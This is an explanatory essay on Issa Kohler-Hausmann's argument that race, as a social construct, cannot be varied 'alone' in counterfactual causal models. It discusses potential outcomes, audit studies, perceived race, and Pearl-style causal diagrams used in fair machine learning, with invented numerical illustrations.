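# Issa Kohler-Hausmann on race as a social construct and as a variable in causal models

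## What does it mean to call race a cause, and why did Holland deny that it could be one?

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale University, criticizes how courts and social scientists detect racial discrimination. They usually ask whether a person would have fared better had their race been different and everything else the same. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), she argues that this question is badly formed because race is a system of social meanings and positions, not a trait that someone could exchange while otherwise staying the same. Her argument starts from a dispute among statisticians, who had debated for decades whether race can be a cause.

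The theory behind the question is called potential outcomes. Kohler-Hausmann follows the compact statement of it in Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), which credits the ideas to his fellow statistician Donald Rubin. The theory begins with units, which are the things that can receive a treatment, such as a pupil, a household or a plot of land. Each unit could receive either a treatment, t, or an alternative, c, which statisticians call the control.

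Take an applicant, u, who sends an employer her résumé. Let t be the case in which she has completed a bookkeeping course and c the case in which she has not. Let Y be 1 if the employer calls her back and 0 if the employer does not. She has two potential outcomes, Yt(u) with the course and Yc(u) without it, and the causal effect of the course on her is the difference between them:

Yt(u) − Yc(u)

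If she would get the call with the course but not without it, the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. If the employer would have called her anyway, the effect is 1 − 1 = 0, even though she took the course and got the call. Because both outcomes are for the same woman, the difference between them is an effect of the course and not of something else about her.

Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the applicant either took the course or did not. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Researchers usually get around it by estimating an average effect over many applicants. If a lottery decides who takes the course, those who took it and those who did not will be alike on average in ambition, experience and everything else, so the difference between their callback rates estimates the average effect. Without a lottery, the difference may be misleading, because the people who sign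 up may be those whom employers would have called anyway.

### Holland's rule

Holland held that the theory no longer applies when race takes the place of the course. Every unit must be open to either treatment, even if no one could arrange it in practice, a requirement he and Rubin summarized as "no causation without manipulation". On this view, a pupil's schooling can be a cause of her test score, but her race or gender cannot. Schooling happens to her and might have gone differently. Race, for Holland, is an attribute, and an attribute can change only if the unit itself changes and stops being the same unit. No single u would then have both outcomes, so there would be no pair of outcomes to subtract.

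Holland illustrated the rule with three explanations of a good exam result. "She did well because her teacher coached her" is a causal claim, because we can describe the alternative in which the teacher did not coach her. On his reading, "She did well because she is a woman" means only that women did better than men on that exam. He was unsure about "She did well because she studied", since studying is voluntary and it is hard to say how one would expose somebody to it.

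Holland also used symbols to argue that, because a person's race takes only one value, the outcome under the other value does not exist. The symbols add less to the argument than they seem to, because an applicant's course record also takes only one value, and Holland still spoke of her outcome under the other. He treated the cases differently because he assumed that her course record could have been different but her race could not, and anyone who rejects that assumption can reject his conclusion.

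The rule excludes more than race. Holland objected to the ordinary-looking hypothesis that a pupil's scholastic achievement affects her choice of secondary school, because he could not see how achievement might be a treatment. He treated smoking as a case that required argument. R. A. Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design, had suggested that smoking might merely mark a genetic difference between smokers and others. His opponents replied that lung cancer rates rise with the amount smoked and are lower among people who stop. Holland read that reply as evidence that smoking is something people do, in greater or smaller amounts, and so could be a cause.

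Some researchers still follow Holland's rule. In *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, Suk and Lyu (2026) discuss an American college admissions test question about basketball that far more boys than girls answered correctly. They think it is unclear what it means to ask how a girl would have answered had she been a boy, so they ask how she would have answered with a typical boy's exposure to sport.

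Kohler-Hausmann finds two difficulties in the statisticians' case against race as a cause. One is that nobody can assign a race to a person when a police officer stops a car or an employer opens an application. The other is that if race is a treatment, people receive it at birth, before nearly everything else an employer might want to know about them, including their schooling, work history, address and manner of speech.

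That ordering matters because researchers normally make groups comparable by controlling for the ways in which they differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that unequal schools leave 60 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants with a degree, and that an employer calls back everyone with a degree and nobody else. The gap in callbacks is 30 percentage points overall, but zero among applicants with the same education. Zero is plainly wrong as a measure of how race has affected these people's chances since birth, because controlling for education removes the difference through which race reduced Black applicants' chances.

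Imagining that the applicant's race changes late, say on the morning of the application, does not avoid the problem, because a white applicant of thirty would ordinarily have been white for thirty years. Kohler-Hausmann borrows the philosopher David Lewis's term "backtracking" for a supposition that requires changing the past in order to change the present. She compares it to asking how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in 2017 would have affected ridership on the Washington Metro. For Clinton to take the oath, many earlier events would have had to go differently, and some of them might have changed ridership on their own.

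### Is an impossible experiment a meaningless question?

James Heckman, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought Holland had confused defining an effect with measuring it. In a 2005 article that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, he wrote that one can define an effect in theory even when no data would allow anyone to measure it. Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, divides the work into three tasks. A researcher first defines the hypothetical states to compare, which takes a theory and some imagination. She then asks whether unlimited data could reveal the difference between them, and finally estimates that difference from the data she has. The definition stands even if she fails at the second or third task. Heckman and Pinto (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, still treat thought experiments as central to causal analysis.

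The philosopher Clark Glymour commented on Holland's article when it appeared, and in 2014 he and Madelyn Glymour replied to this line of thought in *Race and Sex Are Causes*. They set out conditions under which race and sex would count as causes even if causes have to be interventions or events. In *Causal agnosticism about race*, Tolbert (2024) lists the Glymours among those who hold that race is a cause in some way that does not depend on manipulation. He also lists Kohler-Hausmann, who does not doubt that race has effects.

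Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, point out that moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes and heat waves cause deaths, although no one can intervene on either. In each case we know what the alternative would be: no earthquake, no heat wave. They add that being born with two X chromosomes causes lower salaries, where the alternative is being born with an X and a Y. What people can manipulate also changes over time. Doctors learned to lower blood cholesterol, for example, and it would be odd if cholesterol had become a cause only then.

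Holland had not proposed a rule that admits only feasible experiments, though these arguments would be convincing against one. He wrote that causes must be possible treatments "in principle", and he allowed for experiments that ethics or practicality would forbid. He worried about whether a unit could undergo the change and still be the same unit. The sociologist Felix Elwert recognized this as the central disagreement in *Causation and Manipulation III*, a post on a Harvard statistics blog. He wrote that Heckman is right that a counterfactual world can be a purely mental construction, but that one must still be able to construct it coherently, and the statisticians doubted whether anyone could do that for a change of gender.

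The doubt is consistent with Heckman's own standards. Heckman says that without a theory there are no well-defined rules for building hypothetical states, and he criticises Lewis for appealing to the "closest possible worlds" with no way to measure closeness. Someone who wants the effect of race on a hiring decision must therefore specify what changes along with race and what stays fixed. The chromosome example does not specify this. It describes a different life from conception onward, and Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, explains why that is the wrong comparison for a rejected job applicant. Had she lived her whole life as a person of another race, she might never have applied. Weinberger would drop the question of personal identity and ask only whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties.

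Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, think the controversy is largely overblown. They say it would be very strange to deny that race can be a cause of disease, but they ask for care with quantitative claims, such as that a group of white patients would have had a 20% lower risk had they been Afro-Caribbean. This seems right, but it offers little help to people who study discrimination, because they usually need to estimate such a number.

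### Greiner and Rubin change the unit

Rubin returned to the problem with the legal scholar James Greiner. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) asked what a decision-maker would do on perceiving a person's race differently, instead of what would happen to a person whose race changed. The unit is the decision-maker, who may be an employer, an officer or a jury. The treatment is the race that the decision-maker perceives, and treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives it.

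Neither difficulty then applies. A researcher can change the name at the top of a résumé without changing the employer who reads it, even though no one can change an applicant's race on the day she applies. The applicant's schooling and work history come before the employer perceives her race, so the researcher can hold them fixed without removing part of the effect under study.

Audit studies use the same logic and are older than the theory. The experimenter sends matched testers or matched résumés to real decision-makers and varies the signal of race (the résumé version is also called a correspondence study). In the best-known example, which Weinberger takes as his test case, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned stereotypically Black or white names and found that the name affected the callback rate. Four invented employers can illustrate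 the logic. Here t is a name that reads as Black, c is a name that reads as white, and 1 means a callback.

| Employer | Yc(u) | Yt(u) | Effect | Name sent | Response seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | Black | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | white | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | Black | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −1 | white | 1 |

The average effect is −0.5 because two of the four employers would call an applicant with a white name but not the same applicant with a Black name. The experimenter sees only the last two columns. Half of her Black-named résumés and all of her white-named ones drew a callback, so her estimate is also −0.5. With so few employers, that match is luck. If A and B had received the white names and C and D the Black ones, she would have found −1. Random assignment across a large number of employers makes errors this large rare.

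Researchers can also study perception without experiments. Elwert mentions research on orchestras that held auditions behind a screen, so that the jury could not tell a player's gender, and a study of traffic stops that used dusk, when officers find it harder to see a driver's skin colour.

Kohler-Hausmann sets out the assumptions that this method requires. "Black" and "white" must each name one definite treatment that is the same for every decision-maker, though Greiner and Rubin relax this requirement somewhat. The source of the perception must not matter, so a name on paper, a voice on the telephone and a long acquaintance must all lead to the same decision if they leave the same impression of race. One employer's response must not depend on which names other employers received. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow have stressed that, strictly speaking, the experimenter controls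 only the signal and never sees the perception. Studies that are not experiments also require what statisticians call ignorability. Once the researcher has adjusted for what came before the perception, the race that the decision-maker perceives must be unrelated to how that decision-maker would have acted under either perception.

There must also be an identifiable decision-maker. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, a later post in the same series as Elwert's, accepted a sentencing jury or a firm facing a lawsuit, but not "the public" or all the employers in the United States taken as one actor. He concluded that rigorous causal inference of this kind cannot estimate the effect of a candidate's race on an election result. Weinberger thinks that requiring a named decision-maker and an exact moment is too strict even for simple experiments, because we can see that a hiring committee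 treated two names differently without knowing how many people sat on it.

A lawsuit can turn on when the effect of race is taken to begin. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case in which the United States Department of Justice accused the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, of discriminating against Latino drivers. The government's expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected whether a stop ended in a warning, a citation or an arrest. The judge found the analysis inadequate, partly because it left out the severity of each driver's conduct and the driver's manner towards the police. But an officer judges those things after seeing the driver, and the judgement may already reflect the driver's ethnicity. Controlling for it could therefore hide the discrimination that the government was trying to prove, while leaving it out invites the judge's complaint that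 the drivers were not alike. Kohler-Hausmann observes that for some police decisions, no choice of variables avoids both problems.

Measuring the effect of race from the moment a decider perceives it also determines which events the decider is held responsible for. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that much depends on a willingness "to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". Greiner gives two examples in his 2007 post *Timing Is Everything*. The law does not usually hold an employer responsible for discrimination that someone else practised years earlier, so a study of hiring can take applicants' education as given. But the law may not excuse a university that spends less on women's sport because its female students show less interest. Earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest, and if we want the university to counteract that stereotyping, we cannot treat the students'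 preferences as a neutral starting point.

Under Greiner and Rubin's timing of the treatment, perceived race had no effect on the decisions of the employer who called back everyone with a degree. In a suit against the firm, this may be the right answer. The 30-point gap remains, but it arose before the firm saw any résumés, and Weinberger notes that the current employer's perception of an applicant cannot explain how she got her qualifications. Perceived race can therefore stand in for race when we ask what one decision-maker did, but not when we ask why Black applicants as a group get fewer calls.

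Kohler-Hausmann accepts that Greiner and Rubin answered both difficulties as statisticians had stated them. But she argues that a decision-maker cannot perceive two candidates as identical except for race, just as a candidate cannot change race and stay otherwise the same. She and the philosopher Lily Hu develop this objection further in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024).

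## What does Kohler-Hausmann say race is, and why can it not change while everything else stays equal?

Constructivists about race hold that racial categories come from social practices, relations and meanings, not biology. Most social scientists say they accept this view, but Kohler-Hausmann thinks few have noticed that it conflicts with how they measure discrimination. On her account, slavery, colonization, immigration law, segregated housing and unequal access to good jobs made "Black" and "white" into distinct social positions in the United States. The same history taught people to treat skin colour, names and ways of speaking as signs of those positions. People use these signs, which she calls signifiers, to place one another in a category, but the category consists of the relations and meanings behind them.

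Kohler-Hausmann does not conclude that race is imaginary. She points out that a person's race can get them killed for wearing a hooded sweatshirt.

### The island of Royals

To separate the signifier from the category, Kohler-Hausmann imagines an island whose people are either Royal or non-Royal. Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks. They hold the best jobs and most of the wealth, and their tastes count as good taste. Non-Royals step into the road when a Royal comes along the pavement.

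A visiting anthropologist could record every cape and stick and still misunderstand why some islanders step aside. She might decide that the islanders are sharing a narrow pavement sensibly, or that some of them like walking in the road. Neither guess would explain why the people who step aside also do worse in the rest of island life, or why the island's politicians are arguing about a bill to keep everyone on the pavement. She has to learn how Royals stand in relation to everyone else before she can see that the islanders treat the stick as a sceptre and the cape as a sacred robe, and that stepping aside is an act of deference.

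If she takes away one Royal's cape and stick to see whether people still make way, she changes much more than his clothing, because passers-by no longer see a Royal. If they instead notice the cape and stick but attach no further meaning to them, the island no longer has Royals as its people now understand the word, and there is no deference left to explain.

On this view, deference and privilege are part of what being Royal is. Philosophers call this kind of relation constitutive rather than causal. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of diamond and graphite, which both consist of carbon atoms but behave differently because the atoms are arranged differently. A diamond given the structure of graphite would no longer be a diamond.

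### The argument step by step

Her case against an effect of "race alone" runs as follows.

1. An effect of race alone is a difference in outcome between units that differ in race and are otherwise identical.
2. In the United States, race shapes a person's life from before birth, through medical care, neighbourhood and schooling. It also shapes what other people make of her conduct and qualifications.
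3. Changing her race in this full sense therefore changes other facts about her, or changes what those facts mean to the people judging her. The units are no longer identical.
4. Someone might insist on keeping everything else fixed, including the meanings. But then only a signifier has changed, and a signifier without its social meaning is a bodily detail like freckles.
5. So no comparison isolates an effect of race alone. Either the units differ in other ways, or the thing that varies is not race.

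Holland had also said that a unit whose race changed would no longer be the same unit. Kohler-Hausmann keeps that conclusion but gives a different reason, which doesn't depend on whether a body can be changed. A pill that changed a Black woman's skin and features overnight would remove the practical obstacle to changing her body, but history and economics would still prevent it from giving her the life of a white woman.

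Suppose, by comparison, that a researcher wants to know how being Germany rather than Uruguay affects some national outcome. To isolate that effect, she would have to hold history, institutions, language and culture fixed, which would leave nothing recognizably German to vary. She could compare countries grouped by their resources or political history, but then she would be studying those characteristics instead.

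Kohler-Hausmann had already made this argument about neighbourhoods in *Detecting Discrimination In Policing (Or, The Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking…)* (2015). In 2014, 80% of New York's misdemeanour arrests were of Black or Hispanic people, and the arrests were concentrated in precincts where few white people lived. The city argued in court that its stop-and-frisk programme was not discriminatory if a precinct's racial make-up no longer predicted stops once statisticians controlled for crime, patrol strength and social and economic conditions. She asked what the racial variable would then measure, other than the number of residents with certain physical features. Poverty and violence in those precincts were part of the history that had given the racial categories their meaning.

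Her figures also show how little basis there was for comparing these precincts. Those that were at least 75% Black or Hispanic averaged 2.6 times the rate of violent felony complaints found in those that were at least 75% white, and none of the white precincts reached the average rate of the Black and Hispanic ones.

Heckman would call the missing comparison cases a limit of the data, and they do not prove that the effect is undefined. The more serious problem is that "the same precinct, but white" could describe several different places. It might be a precinct whose residents all moved away last year and were replaced by white tenants paying the same rents, or one that banks, landlords and city governments had treated as white for a century. The police would probably behave differently in these two precincts, and "the effect of race" could refer to a comparison with either.

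A researcher also cannot avoid this problem by studying the police commanders' perceptions. Kohler-Hausmann notes that commanders already know the racial make-up of the areas where they send officers, so there is no moment when they first perceive it.

### One diploma, two meanings

Greiner and Rubin have a better case in hiring, because an employer who opens a résumé learns something new. Kohler-Hausmann replies that step 2 covers perception as well as biography. In her view, employers see a Black applicant's qualifications or a white applicant's qualifications from the start, rather than seeing qualifications without a race and then adding one.

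Segregation and official neglect have left large differences in average quality between schools in Black and white neighbourhoods of most big American cities. An employer who knows or assumes this may think less of a high school diploma on a résumé when the name suggests a Black applicant. The same words, "high school diploma", then mean different things to her on different résumés.

The experimenter could try to repair the design by naming a well-known, mostly white school on both résumés, but some employers might then suspect that the Black student had received special treatment. She could instead choose a racially integrated school, but a city may have hardly any, and their pupils may still be sorted by race into different classes. She could add a test score, but tests measure abilities that people develop in unequal surroundings. Kohler-Hausmann does not rule out these choices, but she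 says the experimenter has to defend them with knowledge of how race works and a view of what is fair, because there is no race-neutral way to present the diploma.

The effect of a name depends on what else the résumés say. In an invented example, an employer calls back anyone she thinks has at least a 60% chance of passing a bookkeeping test. She puts the chance at 70% for graduates of schools in white neighbourhoods and 50% for graduates of schools in Black ones. If a résumé doesn't name the school, she guesses its neighbourhood from the applicant's name. When two résumés say only "high school diploma", she calls the applicant with the white name and rejects the one with the Black name. When both name the same school in a white neighbourhood, she calls both applicants. Counting a callback as 1 and a rejection as 0, the effect of the Black name is −1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

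The employer's belief about schools was part of what the applicant's name conveyed to her, so naming the school did not remove a distortion and reveal that the true effect of race was zero. Whether she may fairly hold that belief against an applicant is a moral question, and collecting more data on callbacks will not resolve it.

An experimenter could go further and choose credentials that cancel every average disadvantage segregation has produced, while persuading the employer that none of her stereotypes apply to this applicant. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the search for race alone leads to this kind of experiment. It would detect only a dislike of the bare signifier. Economists call acting on such a dislike taste-based discrimination, and they distinguish it from statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker uses race as a guide to something else, such as skill. The employer with the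 60% threshold has no such dislike, yet she turns away Black applicants whenever the school is missing.

Even the dislike needs a social explanation. If it were a private quirk, like an aversion to freckles, it would be strange for so many employers to share it and for the same people to suffer from it in housing, policing and work. It would also be hard to say why governments should work so hard to stop it.

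### What audit studies show

The title of the 2019 article refers to a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes around New York as "Mr. White". A shop gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without asking for collateral or identification. Kohler-Hausmann treats this as a perfect audit study. She imagines Murphy returning to the shop without the make-up, but with the same clothes and manner, and having to pay.

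She accepts that Murphy paid as a Black man and would not have paid as a white man, but she denies that this fact is what makes the shopkeeper's conduct discrimination. A shopkeeper who gave free newspapers only to people without freckles would also treat two otherwise similar customers differently, but we would just think him odd. To call Murphy's case racial discrimination, we have to know what being Black or white means in that society and judge that people should not act on those meanings in this way.

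For this reason she calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for words such as "coward" and "brutality" that both describe and judge. She argues that audit studies persuade us because nearly everyone already agrees that applicants with the same listed qualifications deserve the same response whatever their race. Experimenters build that agreement into the design when they choose what to put on the résumés.

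The same design settles much less where people do not agree. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés and in identical skirts. If employers prefer the woman, we cannot tell whether they have discriminated against the man until we decide what workplaces may expect men and women to wear. She takes a real example from the lawsuit over admissions at Harvard. The plaintiffs' expert calculated that an Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had more than a 75% chance if Harvard had treated him as Hispanic, and more than 95% if it had treated him as African American. Kohler-Hausmann says people could accept these figures and still disagree about whether Harvard had wronged him.

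These examples are good evidence that a difference in treatment is not enough for discrimination, but they do not show that the difference is irrelevant. If Murphy had received a free newspaper on both visits, nobody would accuse this shopkeeper of favouring white customers. The moral judgement about him therefore depends partly on comparing the two visits.

### What does a prosecutor perceive?

The 2019 article left open what goes on in a decision-maker's mind. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann address this question in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, which appeared online in December 2024. They contrast a thin account, on which perceiving someone's race means only forming a belief about their skin colour or ancestry, with a thick account, which they defend. On the thick account, perceiving race also brings to mind associations, expectations and feelings through which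 the perceiver makes sense of everything else.

They illustrate the difference with a society that believes in witches. An experimenter shows people a woman who waves a small stick and moves her lips. One group sees her with a pointed hat and warts, and the other sees her without them. The experimenter might say both groups saw the same behaviour by women of different status. But the first group would say they saw a witch casting a spell with a wand, and the second would say they saw a lady waving a branch and talking to herself. One can study these perceptions without believing in witches, just as one can study perceptions of race while rejecting the biology that many people associate with it.

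Hu and Kohler-Hausmann draw their evidence about race from social psychology. Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard reported in 1996 that people are more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing is Black. Jonathan Freeman and colleagues found in 2011 that clothing also affects how people perceive race. People were more likely to classify a person as white in high-status clothes and as Black in low-status clothes. These findings are strong evidence against the idea that perceiving race never alters the perception of anything else. They are weaker evidence that the two perceptions can never be told apart, since one can influence the other without fully determining it.

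The thick account leads the two authors to rewrite the estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Suppose that researchers want to know how an arrested person's race affects a prosecutor's decision to bring charges. Let D be the race that the prosecutor perceives, b for Black or w for white. Let X stand for the other contents of the file, such as the number of earlier arrests, and let Y be 1 if the prosecutor brings charges and 0 if not. The usual estimand is the average, written E, of the difference

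Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)

The comma separates race from the file, as if a prosecutor could respond to "no earlier arrests" without connecting it to anyone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose this instead:

Y(D = b DX = bx) − Y(D = w DX = wx)

Here bx means a record belonging to a person the prosecutor perceives as Black, and wx means the same record belonging to a person she perceives as white. They reject the common suggestion that race and record merely "interact", because that would be like explaining the effect of reading the word "effect" as an interaction between the letter "e" and the letters "ffect".

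Their main example is location. To make two cases alike, researchers tell prosecutors that a Black person and a white person were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. But prosecutors who have expectations about who spends time in Brownsville will find the Black arrestee's presence there unremarkable and the white arrestee's surprising, so matching the location also introduces a difference between the cases. Giving both people a clean record has a similar effect, because a prosecutor who believes that Black people run a higher lifetime risk of arrest may find it more remarkable that the Black arrestee has never been arrested before.

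Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this argument to a study in which Johann Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their files were similar. Gaebler's team took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging, but said they had not tried to measure discrimination at earlier stages, such as arrest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that earlier discrimination affects who ends up in a prosecutor's files and also helps shape what the prosecutor believes about those people.

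They then ask whether equal charging rates are fair. Suppose that, because of discriminatory policing, three earlier arrests are weaker evidence of wrongdoing for a Black person than for a white person. A prosecutor who took this into account might charge Black arrestees less often than white arrestees with the same number of arrests. The usual reading is that she would be discriminating against white people. Another view of fairness is that she would be correcting for a biased record, and that a prosecutor who charged both groups equally would be repeating the bias. We cannot choose between these views from the charging rates alone.

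Their objection to separating the stages is less convincing as a point about responsibility. A prosecutor can act on a belief that years of biased policing helped to create, and we can still ask what she did with it and what the police did before her. But the objection does establish that matching the files does not remove the influence of earlier discrimination on her beliefs.

### Is the effect undefined, or misnamed?

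The five-step argument does not fully support its conclusion when the unit is a decision-maker. The employer is the same unit whichever name she reads. If the name leads her to think less of the diploma, that is one way the name affects her decision. The experimenter has to keep the other words on the résumé the same, but not the employer's interpretation of them. Step 1 requires the employer to see the applicants as identical, which is more than the theory of potential outcomes needs.

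The Germany example changes if we study how observers respond to a country's name instead of studying the country itself. A shop could label half of a batch of identical knives "Made in Germany" and the other half "Made in Uruguay", and count how many of each it sold. The label would affect sales through everything that customers associate with the two countries, so nobody would need to isolate Germanness to measure the label's effect.

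The rewritten estimand is still a difference between two potential outcomes. If researchers sent prosecutors the same pair of files, both formulas would describe the same experiment and yield the same number. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have changed the description of what the prosecutors responded to. Their own evidence also depends on such comparisons, since we can learn that race alters the meaning of a push only by comparing reactions to similar pushes by people of different races.

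So for audit studies the effect is defined, and the objection is to calling it the effect of race alone. The name still matters a good deal, because a court that hears "the effect of race was zero" may conclude that race played no part, when the researcher has shown only that race made no difference once every résumé listed a good school. Kohler-Hausmann is right that such a result cannot clear an employer who turns away Black applicants with only a diploma.

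A ticked box on a form, a written description and a face may each bring different beliefs to mind. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note that researchers who call all of these "perception of race" assume that the differences between them don't matter. The effect of "perceiving someone as Black" is well defined only if that assumption holds or the researcher specifies which cue she means, whereas the effect of putting a particular name on a particular résumé is well defined without it.

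Police records allow a comparison that comes close to what step 1 requires. Gera and Pierson (2024) found that police were more likely to search or arrest a driver when they perceived the driver as Hispanic than when they perceived the same driver as white. Because the comparison is within the same driver, differences between drivers' upbringings or lives cannot explain the gap. The stops may still differ in other ways. Freeman and colleagues found that clothes affect how people classify a stranger's race, so a driver in work clothes might be more likely both to look Hispanic to an officer and to arouse suspicion for some other reason. That would bias the estimate, but hidden common causes are an ordinary problem, and researchers can investigate this one without first deciding what race is.

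## Why does Kohler-Hausmann deny that race is a separable variable in a causal model?

An audit study changes a signal of race on one file at a time, but researchers who want to explain a whole pattern of admissions, loans or arrests often draw a causal diagram with race or sex as a variable. Computer scientists use these diagrams to define fairness in software that predicts, for example, whether a borrower will default. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that these diagrams represent a social category as a trait that produces effects, when many of those effects are part of the category itself. They argue mainly about sex but intend the point to cover race too.

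### Arrows, equations and modularity

Most of these diagrams follow the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from X to Y means that a change in X would change Y. The diagram represents a set of equations called a structural causal model. Each equation gives one variable as a function of its direct causes, usually with some random variation added.

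Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x. The intervention removes whatever normally determines X and leaves every other equation alone, so any resulting change in an outcome Y must come from X. This works only if the model is modular, meaning that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. If setting X also changed the equation for Y, we couldn't tell how much of the change in Y was an effect of X.

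Pearl's standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, and women sometimes did slightly better than men, because more women had applied to departments with many applicants for each place. If S is an applicant's sex, D the department she chooses and A the admission decision, then

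D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

Sex can affect admission directly, as an input to g, or indirectly, by changing the department that goes into g. To find a direct effect, Pearl changes S in g without letting that change affect D. For the controlled direct effect, he sends everybody to the same department, say mathematics, and compares the admission rate when every applicant reports being male with the rate when every applicant reports being female. For the natural direct effect, he leaves applicants in the departments they would choose anyway and changes only the sex they report. For the indirect effect, he keeps S fixed in g and moves applicants to the departments they would have chosen if their sex had been different. Each calculation assumes that g would stay the same even if sex no longer influenced the choice of department.

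Pearl treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination. *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) reports that he supports this reading with *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which a court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider this an incomplete account of American law at best, because the federal statute on employment discrimination also covers decisions in which race or sex was one motive among several.

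### Does being Catholic cause people to go to Mass?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin their argument with religion because most people already think of a religion as a set of shared beliefs and practices. Suppose a causal diagram connects being Catholic to believing in papal infallibility, believing in the resurrection of Christ, attending Sunday Mass and some outcome, such as a job offer. Whoever draws it has to decide whether the beliefs and practices cause a person to be Catholic or being Catholic causes the beliefs and practices.

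They reject both options. A rock that breaks a window exists before the break and apart from it. Catholicism does not exist apart from the Pope and the Mass, because they are part of what makes it that religion. The relation is constitutive, like that between deference and being Royal on Kohler-Hausmann's island. People use the word "because" for both relations, which can make them hard to tell apart. John may be Catholic because his parents raised him in the Church, which is a cause, or because he holds its beliefs and takes part in its rites, which is what being Catholic consists of.

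Suppose that all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue. If the diagram were modular, "Catholic" would still mean what it means today and would keep its links with papal infallibility, infant baptism and everything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is plainly wrong, because the religion itself would have changed.

They make the same argument about sex in Berkeley admissions. More men than women apply to mathematics departments, and people associate mathematics with men. If these patterns are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, a researcher cannot remove them and assume admissions officers would still respond to "female" as they do now.

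The argument also applies to race if unequal schooling, income and neighbourhoods are part of the social position that "Black" refers to in the United States. An arrow from race to schooling would then represent part of race as an effect of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore doubt that we learn much about discrimination by asking what effect race would have if Black families and neighbourhoods were as well off as white ones. The argument may be even stronger for race than for sex. A node for sex can refer to chromosomes and hormones, which affect the body in any society. On the constructivist account, race has no comparable basis, so a node for race alone could refer only to signifiers.

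The argument also has a moral side, which extends Kohler-Hausmann's point about freckles. A law against discriminating over attached earlobes would seem pointless today, but we might want one if schools had long steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and employers expected less of them. So the indirect effects that a researcher removes from the calculation are part of why we object to the direct effect.

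Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give no test for telling what makes up a category from what the category causes. Weinberger denies that if race is socially constructed, it must be nothing more than its manifestations. The causal picture also fits an individual's life quite well, since people class a child as Black years before she finishes school, and this can affect how her teachers treat her. One child's poor schooling is an effect of her place in the category, even if worse schools for Black children in general are part of what the category means.

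### Which number has to stay the same?

The following figures are invented. They describe a model with three variables: race, schooling (whether an applicant has a degree) and callbacks.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a degree | 60% | 30% |
| Callback rate with a degree | 50% | 40% |
| Callback rate without a degree | 20% | 10% |

The overall callback rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38% for white applicants and 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19% for Black applicants. The direct effect of being Black, with schooling held fixed, is −10 percentage points whether or not the applicant has a degree. The other 9 points of the gap come from schooling.

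Suppose a researcher wants to know what would happen if schooling no longer differed by race. In the model, she changes the 30% to 60% and leaves the callback rates as they are. Black applicants' overall callback rate becomes 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%, which is still 10 points below the white rate.

On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument, she cannot assume that this 10-point direct effect would stay the same. In the example, Black applicants are half as likely as white applicants to have a degree, which may be one reason employers think less of Black applicants who do have one. If the difference in schooling disappeared and employers' attitudes changed with it, the callback rates for Black applicants might rise to 47% with a degree and 17% without one. Their overall rate would then be 35%, 3 points below the white rate. The gap might instead widen if employers resented the change.

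A causal modeller can reply by adding a variable for the racial gap in schooling across the whole society, drawing an arrow from it to employers' attitudes, and letting callbacks depend on those attitudes. The larger model could predict the 3-point gap, provided she could estimate how attitudes would respond. For that prediction, it does not matter whether the gap in schooling causes employers' idea of Black people or is part of what "Black" means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could answer that the larger model still has one node called "race" for a category whose meaning has changed, and that this affects whether we should regard the remaining 3 points as the same kind of discrimination. But the direct effect's instability is not enough to show that race cannot be a variable.

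### One applicant or a whole society

An experimenter who adds a degree to one Black applicant's résumé does not change what employers in general believe about Black people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can make changes like the added degree. They imagine Clara, a Catholic who rejects Pope Francis and has not been to Mass since she was six, and agree that an experimenter could describe her to an employer and record the employer's decision.

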